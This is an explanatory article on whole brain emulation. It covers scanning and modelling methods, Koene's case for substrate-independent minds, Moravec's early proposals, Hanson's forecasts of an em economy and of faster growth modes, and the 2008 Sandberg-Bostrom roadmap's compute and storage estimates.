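# Whole brain emulation, substrate-independent minds and The Age of Em

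## What a brain emulation is and what the idea depends on

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer. Researchers would preserve the brain, scan its cells and the connections between them, build a software model of those cells, and run the model with a robot body or a virtual world attached. A good enough copy would behave much as the brain's owner would have, with the same memories, skills and habits. The idea is relevant to the study of machine intelligence because it might produce a machine with human abilities before anyone understands how intelligence works.

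Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and placed the modelling of mouse and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage. Much of the literature therefore asks what would follow if emulation worked, and two writers have shaped that discussion more than most.

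Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts an economy in which copied human minds do most of the work.

Randal Koene has a master's degree in electrical engineering from Delft and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from McGill, according to *Randal A. Koene*, a biography published by Carboncopies, the organisation he founded. He argues that people should make it possible for their minds to run on different physical systems, so that a mind no longer depends on the survival of one biological brain.

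### From a brain to a running model

Neurons are cells that pass electrical signals to one another. Each keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When signals from other cells push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to other neurons. At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, the spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses differ in strength and learning changes them, so copying a person's memories requires copying those strengths accurately. A human brain has up to a hundred billion neurons and at least a thousand times as many synapses. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them.

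The work would begin while the brain is alive, because neurons stop firing after death. In the sequence Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers first record neurons firing, using electrodes or fluorescent markers viewed under a microscope, and sometimes switch chosen neurons on or off to see what changes. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Scanning the brain this way destroys it, so the method is called a destructive scan.

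Next, the modeller can treat each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or write equations for each kind of channel that lets charged atoms through its membrane. The modeller uses some of the recordings to help set the numbers in those equations and holds back others to test the model. Finally, the modeller connects the model to a real or simulated body, which supplies sensory input and turns the model's output into movement.

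A brain emulation would need some form of body. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected that a copied mind with no connection to the world would go mad or attempt suicide. He thought even crude eyes and fingers would let it write novels or do mathematics.

In the same essay Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can study what the program does and write a replacement, or can make the new machine imitate the old one and copy the program over without reading it. Brain emulation takes the second approach. It requires good models of the brain's small parts and an accurate record of how one brain arranges them, but not an explanation of why that arrangement produces thought. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the first detailed roadmap for the technology, Sandberg and Bostrom largely agreed, but added that researchers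 need some theory of brain function to know which data to collect, and more of it to tell whether a model is working.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation need only match a system's outputs, but an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguished simulating a brain from emulating it. Let $x(t)$ be the state of a brain at time $t$, $I$ its inputs and $O(t)$ its outputs. A rule $f$ determines the next state, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and a rule $g$ determines the outputs, $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A computer model has its own state $X(t)$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$. The model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F$ and $f$ are also the same rule once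 each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain.

Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's behavior exactly is too strict, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs no longer match. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard: the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

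Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different internal states could have led to the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

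Koene drew the contrast differently in a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). If fifty programs, each a few hundred lines long, perform the same task in slightly different ways, a programmer can study them all and write a representative amalgam, or copy one line by line. Koene called the amalgam a simulation and the line-by-line copy an emulation. He was criticizing the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model brain tissue, which generated its circuits by sampling from measurements of many animals, in some cases of more than one species. Such a circuit can show realistic rhythms and even learn a task, but it does not contain any individual's memories.

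Whole brain emulation, as Hanson and Koene use the term, requires the right mechanism, which the diary model lacks. It also has to emulate a particular person, which the amalgam does not do, though its mechanism may be sound.

An emulation also has to cover the whole brain, though people use that term loosely. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the original. They also set a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", using scales for features such as the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the capacity to change with experience. A model that exceeds this standard counts as a candidate emulation, but only comparison with the animal can show how faithful it is.

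Koene dates his coining of "whole brain emulation" to February or March 2000, on the mailing list of the Mind Uploading Research Group. The date fits den Otter's message *minduploading.org* of 18 March 2000, which pointed readers to a website for the "Whole Brain Emulation research project". Koene wanted to clear up the confusion caused by using "mind uploading" for the entire subject. He thought that term was a better name for one event, the transfer of a mind from a brain to something else. Uploading in that sense is something a person might undergo, whether or not they survive it, while emulation is the technical method. Koene's goal is a substrate-independent mind, one whose functions can run on several kinds of hardware, including biological hardware. He counted six technical routes to it and called emulation the most conservative because it copies what is there without redesigning it.

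### Six claims, and who needs them

Arguments about emulation often fail to distinguish claims that can be true or false independently. Hanson's forecast and Koene's case depend on different subsets of the same six claims.

| | Claim | Hanson's forecast | Koene's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can capture the relevant detail of a brain | Needed | Needed |
| 2 | That detail is enough to reproduce behaviour | Needed | Needed |
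| 3 | Running the result becomes cheap | Needed | Helpful; mass copying is no part of the aim |
| 4 | Emulation arrives before other human-level AI | Needed | The danger that it will not is his reason for haste |
| 5 | The result is conscious | Needed only for his view that em lives go well | Needed |
| 6 | The result is the same person | Not needed | Needed |

Capturing the detail is harder than drawing a wiring diagram. Electron microscopes show where neurons touch but reveal little about the chemicals a synapse uses or the channels in a membrane, both of which help determine how a cell responds. Recording every neuron in action would supply much of the missing information. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and they expect the gap to persist in mammals. For a human brain, researchers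 would therefore have to infer much of what each cell does from its shape and chemistry. Koene recognized that if two neurons can look alike and behave differently, a scan of their shapes will not tell them apart. In 2013 he called the early results promising but the question open, and it remains open.

Whether a successful scan contains enough information depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways that a summary can replace. Computers have this property, so one can imitate a chip's logic without tracking the currents inside it, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains have it at the level of the synapse, for example, a model can leave out individual molecules. Hanson argued in 1994 that a workable summary should exist, because brain states survive small disturbances. Experimenters have changed an animal's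 sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons, which is some evidence against this view. The result shows that small causes can have large effects, which is a problem for a crude model, but it does not show that a model has to include molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if no suitable scale existed.

The low cost of emulations matters to Hanson because his argument is about labour markets. He calls a working emulation of a human brain an em. Anyone with spare hardware and access to an em's file can copy it, and the copy starts with the same memories and training. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires is a spur. Ems can also run at different speeds. At 1,000 times human speed, an em would experience 1,000 hours of subjective time in one hour of clock time.

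If all this costs little, employers can add workers as fast as factories can make computers. Competition then drives pay towards a subsistence wage, which for an em barely covers hardware, energy and cooling. The time the economy takes to double its output falls from years to weeks. None of this happens if an em costs more to run than a human costs to hire. Koene's aim depends less on the price, because a person who wants to outlive their brain needs only one running copy and perhaps a backup.

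Since his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", Hanson's argument has assumed that brain emulations, or ems, arrive before other AI reaches human level. In *The Age of Em* he assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems appeared. Otherwise, cheaper software would take the jobs and employers would have little reason to hire ems. That software could even come from neuroscience, since brain-inspired AI uses mechanisms that researchers have learned from brains without copying any particular person's brain.

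Koene treats the same possibility as a threat. If an intelligence that can compete with ours appears before substrate-independent minds do, he wrote, "we may never have another chance to achieve it." In Koene (2011), *Embracing competitive developments*, he had already framed his case in terms of natural selection "at every scale". The later chapter calls for an intensive programme. He thought the projects could mostly run in parallel, so he expected more funding to produce substrate-independent minds sooner.

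People who expect an emulation to be conscious usually rely on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. Sandberg and Bostrom list filling a human job and having subjective experience as separate criteria for a successful emulation, and they judged that the first required no strong metaphysical assumptions. Hanson also separates the two. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said consciousness and identity were fascinating questions that he was going to ignore. Employers pay for work, and an em that only acted as if it had feelings would do the same work.

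The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind." As evidence, he noted that the book contains little about biological humans and that Hanson uses "your descendants" to mean ems. This objection doesn't affect the reasoning about wages, which depends only on behaviour, but it counts against the neutrality of Hanson's evaluations. Hanson writes that being an em seems good to most ems. In answers that Caplan published on Econlib (2016), Hanson scored futures from 0 to 10, giving 5 to one that reaches the em stage and 2 to one in which humans continue without any AI until they die out. He added that his personal values should have no bearing on the quality of the book. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but the scores make little sense unless ems have experiences. In a second Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that if ems feel nothing,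 talk of their welfare is nonsense, and giving up human welfare for their sake could be an enormous mistake.

Hanson needs to assume even less about personal identity. His economy requires volunteers for scans that will destroy their brains, but only a few, because he expects most ems to descend from between a few hundred and a thousand people. The volunteers have to believe that they will survive, or not mind if they don't, but the labour supply doesn't depend on whether they are right.

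Koene wants to continue a personality and "a manner of experiencing". An emulation that worked very well but felt nothing would defeat that purpose, and so would a conscious one that was a new person with a dead person's memories.

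## Early proposals and the first economics of copied minds, 1988 to 2001

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, six years before Hanson's essay on uploads, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec described an operation for moving a person's mind into a computer. He adapted the description for *After Life* (Moravec, 1989). Moravec expected robots to overtake people and saw uploading as a way for people to keep up. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

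The patient stays awake throughout. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. The hand maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres and records the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of human brain anatomy to write a program that models the layer, then runs it on a computer beside the table. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, so the surgeon can compare their outputs and adjust the program until they nearly match.

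The patient then gets a button that makes electrodes override the living layer and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts the layer away and starts on the next. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the computer takes control of a new body. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a variant in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons.

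Unlike a destructive scan of a preserved brain, this procedure lets the surgeon test each piece of the model against the tissue it replaces while that tissue still works. But the instruments have to record every neuron in the layer as it fires, which is not yet possible in a human brain. Philosophers later used gradual replacement in arguments about consciousness. Moravec was more interested in what the patient could do afterwards, such as think a thousand times faster, keep backups or run several copies at once.

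In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) did not think copying brains was the way to build intelligent machines. He called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining working brains is so tedious. He expected robotics to succeed sooner, producing machines that reason as well as people in the 2030s.

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined a vast computer network in which AIs and uploaded people sell their work to pay for memory and processing time. He thought the uploaded people would compete poorly with the AIs. To stay sane, an uploaded mind would need a simulated body and surroundings, which an equally intelligent AI could do without. Moravec estimated that the mind would take up less than $10^{15}$ bits and that the body and surroundings might need a thousand times as much. The uploaded person would also have to turn data into familiar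 objects, such as books or gold coins, and then back into ideas.

A few people might make a living from art with a human flavour. The rest would have good reason to strip down the simulated body, and then buy more efficient replacements for their mental processes from the AIs. Moravec wrote that the resulting mind could "in no sense be considered any longer human." This scenario assumes that AIs already match human minds. Hanson, who thanked Moravec for comments on his 1994 essay, considered what would happen if they did not.

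### If uploads come first

Hanson began with the possibility that designing an intelligent machine is one of the hardest problems people will ever attempt. That was his impression from working in AI, though he acknowledged that many in the field disagreed. If he was right, computers would match the brain's raw power well before anyone could program them to think. Brain emulation, which doesn't require knowing how to do that, might come first. Human labour would then still be scarce and valuable when the first ems, which he called uploads at the time, began looking for work.

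He illustrated what would follow with an em who practises contract law and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy already knows contract law and can start earning at once. If wages are well above what it needs, it can even borrow the money for its own hardware and still be glad to exist while repaying the loan. Copying continues until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. A few ems who think this way are enough to bring wages down this far, as long as they don't collude to keep them up. Many other contract lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of contract lawyers has risen, and a large share of those now working are copies of one person.

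Human populations have not responded to rising wages like this in recent centuries. Hanson thought evolution would eventually favour people who wanted as many descendants as the economy could support, but that the world was changing too fast for evolution to catch up. Copying would let it catch up, because only the supply of hardware and loans limits the number of ems. Lenders can also pay for training, so occupations in which no em has experience are safe only for a while. *The Age of Em* later developed this wage argument at length.

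Hanson argued that copying would continue even after wages fell below a comfortable level, although few people today would agree to work for a bare living. Ems who accepted such wages would make many copies, while those who refused would make none. The typical em would soon have the values of the few originals most willing to work for low pay and to value life when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, who would be the most likely to repay.

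In the long run, selection would favour ems whose choices bring their lineage the best financial return, not those who copy themselves most freely, because an em who makes copies that can't earn their keep loses the wealth needed to make more. It would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. If a copy takes on a risky venture and fails, it may no longer be able to pay for its hardware. Hanson expected ems to come to regard this as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because those who did would accept ventures that ems who saw it as dying would turn down. He suspected that human values were varied and flexible enough to supply such workers without torture or drugs, but he had no evidence about how people would feel after becoming ems.

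Total wealth should rise even as wages fall, because the extra workers add to output and make other capital more valuable. Hanson argued that a human who owned a typical mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, could stop working and still get richer. Someone whose only asset was the ability to work would lose out. He advised readers to diversify their investments, or to save more if they couldn't.

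He advised governments not to ban ems or copying. A ban would last only until another country went ahead, and hardware would keep getting cheaper while it lasted. The change would then be more sudden when it came, and the first few ems would have a bigger lead over later ones. If voters demanded action, he preferred a tax on ems and copies, with the proceeds going to people the change had made worse off. He noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. He also warned against taxing ems very heavily, treating them as property, or banishing them to space or the sea, since segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

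The bioethicist James Hughes called this a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In the email exchange that Hanson and Hughes (2007) published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hughes doubted that most people would share in the gains. He wanted a basic income, and regulation to slow the transition. Hanson answered that governments could keep em wages high only by preventing the vast majority of ems from existing. He also asked whom redistribution should help, since a clan of copies can be poor per copy but rich in total, and a human can earn far more than any em but still struggle because staying alive costs humans more.

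Hanson's point about wages holds if copying is cheap and ems are willing, but it doesn't address Hughes's worry about who owns the capital. Hanson had partly conceded that worry in 1994, when he wrote that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone.

### Growth as a sequence of modes

The 1994 essay contains no equations. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used economic history to estimate how fast a future economy might grow. He revised the paper several times, and in the May 2000 version he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC.

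A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time. Hanson first treated world output as the sum of several such quantities:

$$Y(t)=\sum_i c_i\,2^{t/\tau_i}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the doubling time of growth mode $i$ and $c_i$ sets its initial size. A fast mode that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a long time and then overtakes the slower ones. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore combined the modes in another way, with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

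$$C(x,y)=(x^a+y^a)^{1/a}$$

When $a=1$, this is an ordinary sum. Higher values make the switch between modes sharper, and values just above zero make it very gradual. The three-mode fit now had an error of 1.7%, and Hanson preferred this version.

| Mode | Doubling time as a sum (start of dominance) | Doubling time with CES (start of dominance) |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years (2,000,000 BC) | 224,000 years (2,000,000 BC) |
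| Farming | 860 years (4700 BC) | 909 years (4856 BC) |
| Unnamed | 58 years (1730) | none |
| Industry | 15 years (1903) | 6.3 years (2020) |

Hanson later gave a simpler extrapolation for general readers, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He used round doubling times of 250,000 years for foraging, 900 for farming and 15 for industry, so growth had sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. If the next change falls in the same range, the new doubling time is:

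$$\frac{15\text{ years}}{60}\approx 91\text{ days}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{15\text{ years}}{250}\approx 22\text{ days}$$

The article gives "a week to a month", which does not follow from a 15-year starting point. Starting from the CES figure of 6.3 years gives a closer result of 9 to 38 days.

To estimate when the next growth mode might begin, Hanson counted how many times the economy had doubled in each era: nine under foraging, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry. By that count, a new mode was already overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the next mode would begin around 2075.

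### Problems with the extrapolation

The forecast rests on only two past transitions and depends heavily on which curve one fits to them. Hanson's two versions fit history almost equally well, but the CES version gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the sum of exponentials gives a range from about 18 days to four years. The ranges differ largely because the sum of exponentials includes the odd 58-year mode as an era, which adds two much smaller speed-ups to the precedents.

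The timing was just as unsettled. In June 1998, Hanson wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) that a faster growth mode might arrive within about 50 years. That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998), he used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and put the move to fast growth about 150 years away.

The early data are also largely reconstructions. Hanson took most of his series from the economic historian DeLong (1998), who inferred early output from population estimates. Many of those estimates came from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes their method as "educated guess-work". DeLong also multiplied output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, and admitted that the figure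 was somewhat arbitrary. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates and a genetic study that could not reject steady exponential growth. That evidence is consistent with a single foraging mode, but also with many other histories.

Hanson agreed that the early data were poor but still tested the model. He fitted both curves to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred CES version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

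In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compared his model with archaeological evidence. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He took two recent archaeological reports as support, one of unexpectedly early stone-tipped spears and the other of a 20,000-year-old settlement with artefacts typical of much later sites. But gradual change would be just as likely if growth had accelerated continuously, without distinct modes.

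Recent growth is another test, and the CES version does poorly on it. Its fitted curve implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years during the first two decades of this century. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Adding DeLong's allowance for new goods, about 0.7% a year, shortens the actual doubling time only to about 16 years.

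Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also pointed out an odd implication of adding up exponentials. The growth behind the industrial revolution would already have been under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice. In his own model growth accelerates as the economy gets larger. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, it is:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=s\,y^{1+B}$$

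where $y$ is world output and $s$ is a constant. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The next doubling then takes about a third less time, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. His median date for infinite output was 2047.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. He didn't expect output to become infinite. Similar curves have predicted poorly in the past. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* includes extrapolations from data for 1300 to 1950 that put the explosion in the late twentieth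 century.

Both approaches make another acceleration plausible, but only Hanson's gives a specific new doubling time, and that estimate rests on very few precedents. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days. In 2008 he defended his approach by arguing that it would be foolish either to expect every past pattern to continue or to ignore past patterns.

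Hanson suggested that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This could explain why faster growth did not come sooner, but neither it nor the fitted curve explains what would cause the next acceleration. His other growth paper examined one possible cause, machines that can do human jobs.

### Wages when machines can replace workers

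Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he first drafted in 1998 and that later writers cite as 2001, added intelligent machines to a standard growth model:

$$Y=A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma},\qquad L=H+U$$

Output $Y$ depends on general technology $A$, labour $L$, ordinary computers $M$ and all other capital $K$, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers $H$ and machines $U$ intelligent enough to replace them one for one. These machines would include ems and any other AI that could do a person's job. Ordinary computers complement workers by making each one more productive.

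In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, $\alpha Y/L$. As long as intelligent machines cost too much to be worth building, $U$ is zero and the wage is $\alpha Y/H$. This wage rises with output per person, and cheaper computers help raise it.

Eventually computers become so cheap that it pays to build machine workers. Employers will then pay a human no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work:

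$$w=P\,(I+\delta)$$

Here $P$ is the price of the machine, $I$ is the interest rate and $\delta$ is the rate at which machine prices fall. The owner has to recover the interest on the purchase and the machine's loss of value. If $I$ and $\delta$ are steady, wages fall at the same rate as machine prices. When computer prices halve every two years, wages do too, and they can drop below what a human needs to live on. People who own capital can still grow richer, as in the 1994 essay.

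Meanwhile, output grows much faster. When growth is steady, its rate is:

$$g_Y=\frac{g_A+\tilde\alpha\,g_H+\tilde\gamma\,\delta}{1-\beta-\tilde\gamma}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_H$ are the growth rates of technology and the human population. Before machine workers, $\tilde\alpha=\alpha$ and $\tilde\gamma=\gamma$. Afterwards, factories can make as much labour as the economy wants, so $\tilde\alpha=0$ and $\tilde\gamma=\alpha+\gamma$. Hanson chose $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$, with technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes $\delta$ about 34.7%:

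$$\text{before: }\frac{1+0.25\times1.5+0.02\times34.7}{1-0.5-0.02}\approx4.3\%$$

$$\text{after: }\frac{1+0.27\times34.7}{1-0.5-0.27}\approx45\%$$

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months, a tenfold acceleration that is much smaller than the 60- to 250-fold speed-ups in the historical extrapolation. Hanson argued that history made such growth less far-fetched, citing his 1998 projection that the economy would double every one to two years from around 2025. He said the projection was very uncertain, and 2025 passed without any such change.

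In this simple version, every job becomes doable by machines at the same time. Hanson also modeled a more gradual version, in which he ranked jobs by how much better humans are at them than machines. Machines first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then move up the ranking as computers get cheaper. Cheap machine work in some jobs makes human work in the others more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time. They fall once machines do most jobs, unless the human advantage in the remaining ones keeps growing quickly enough.

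Machines could take over jobs quickly. In one example, the human advantage differs by a factor of three between jobs a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking. In that case, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if output per person grew an average of 22% a year. In 2008 Hanson argued that ems would make a rapid change especially likely, because they would be about as good as humans at most tasks.

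The growth result depends heavily on computer prices continuing to fall. If they stopped falling, the formula would give about 4.3% growth even with machine workers, no faster than before. But Hanson also deliberately left out effects that would speed growth up. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering $\tilde\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth was no longer possible. Because the results are so sensitive, the model is better evidence that growth could accelerate a great deal than it is for any particular rate.

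The fall in wages depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people. Hanson showed that if customers insist on human service for some things, and human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, wages rise with output again and the doubling time is still only 27 months. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues more generally that even if machines could produce everything without people, human work might still complement theirs to some degree, in which case plentiful machines would keep wages high. This is less reassuring about ems than about other machines, since a copy of a skilled worker has the same skills as the original. Human wages would then depend mostly on jobs that need a biological body and on customers who prefer biological people.

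## The 2008 roadmap for scanning and running a human brain

In his wage argument, Hanson assumes that someone can scan a brain and run the copy cheaply. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on what that would require. Carboncopies lists both Hanson and Koene among the participants. The following year Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into a roadmap. They asked which machines, methods and measurements an emulation would need, and set aside ethics, identity and theories of mind.

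Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning the brain, translating the images into an inventory of cells and synapses with numbers describing how each behaves, and simulating the result along with a body and surroundings. They thought the hardest and least understood problem was getting those numbers from the images. They were much less worried about the body and surroundings, since even a convincing virtual world should need only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain.

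The roadmap's milestones start with a small piece of nervous tissue, such as a retina, then progress to worms, insects or snails, mice, larger mammals and finally humans. At the insect stage, researchers could train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation remembers the training.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible models on a scale of eleven levels, which they adapted from the workshop participant John Fiala. Level 1 is conventional AI, with no neurons, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions between molecules. The roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6. At level 5 and above, the model divides each neuron into short segments called compartments, each with its own voltage and chemistry.

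| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Forecast year, fast trend | Forecast year, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and the changing state of each synapse | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also the channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | $10^{25}$ | $10^{6}$ | 2044 | 2087 |
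| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | $10^{26}$ | $10^{7}$ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ | $10^{8}$ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules | $10^{43}$ | $3\times10^{14}$ | 2111 | 2201 |

The years are forecasts from 2008 of when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time. A dollar buys ten times as much computing every 3.7 years on the fast trend, taken from supercomputers, and every 6.4 years on the slow trend, taken from ordinary computers. A billion-dollar budget brings the dates forward by 11 years on the fast trend and 19 on the slow one. Level 5 then becomes affordable by 2049 even on the slow trend, which fits Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that level is enough.

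These dates are only for the hardware, not for when anyone will have a scanned brain to run on it. They are based on the assumption that the price of computing will keep falling at a steady rate.

### Running the model

The level 4 figure comes from a simple multiplication. A human brain has roughly $10^{15}$ synapses. The order in which two neurons fire, down to a few thousandths of a second, can determine whether the synapse between them gets stronger or weaker, so the model has to update each synapse about 1,000 times a second:

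$$10^{15}\text{ synapses}\times10^{3}\text{ updates per second}\times1\text{ operation}=10^{18}\text{ operations per second}$$

The roadmap's table allows ten operations per update, which would give $10^{19}$, but the printed total is $10^{18}$. This tenfold difference adds only four to six years to the forecasts.

At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron, 10,000 updates a second and 1,000 operations per update, which comes to $10^{22}$ operations a second for the whole brain. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that running a biophysically detailed human brain in real time would need an exascale computer, which performs about $10^{18}$ operations a second. Much of the gap probably comes from the number of compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues use one or five per neuron when they compare the computing needs of different species, because a handful is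 often enough to reproduce how the parts of a neuron interact. If they are right, detailed models need thousands of times less computing power than the roadmap implied.

Computers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such simulation, the Digital Twin Brain, which has 86 billion very simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, about a twentieth of the $10^{15}$ that the roadmap assumed. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its wiring follows statistical rules drawn from medical brain scans and doesn't copy any individual's synapses. The fast trend's forecast that a million dollars would be enough to run a level 4 brain in real time by 2019 was therefore far too optimistic.

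Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about $10^{14}$ operations a second, which one modern graphics processor can manage. But the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and their example processor has 0.288 terabytes, so the model has to be split across several processors. Whenever a neuron fires, the signal has to reach thousands of synapses, many of them stored on other chips, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

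The roadmap's appendix on computer trends contains an early sign of this problem. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access speed took 18.9 years to improve as much. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested using many processors, each with its own memory, but that makes the connections between processors more important.

Hanson's fast ems would make both problems worse. An em running at 1,000 times human speed needs 1,000 times as many operations per second, and its hardware has to be compact. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that the parts of a real-time emulation could be up to 300 kilometres apart, because light travels that far in a millisecond, the least time a signal takes to cross a living brain. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit is 300 metres.

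### Scanning the tissue

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop participants broadly agreed that tracing them would require images with pixels 5 nanometres wide, taken from slices 50 nanometres thick. Each pixel then represents a small block of tissue, called a voxel. For a brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres, the number of voxels is:

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{6}\text{ mm}^3}{5\times5\times50\text{ nm}^3}=\frac{1.4\times10^{24}\text{ nm}^3}{1250\text{ nm}^3}\approx1.1\times10^{21}$$

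At one byte per voxel, the images fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, mainly because they allow two bytes per voxel. For comparison, they cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025.

Storage is very expensive but probably not a fundamental obstacle. Recent software can compress brain images by up to 128 times without making it harder to trace neurons later, which would reduce 2.8 zettabytes to about 22 exabytes, or 22 million terabytes. Researchers could also extract what they need from each batch of images and delete the rest, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. The finished level 4 model takes up less than a hundred-thousandth as much space as the raw images.

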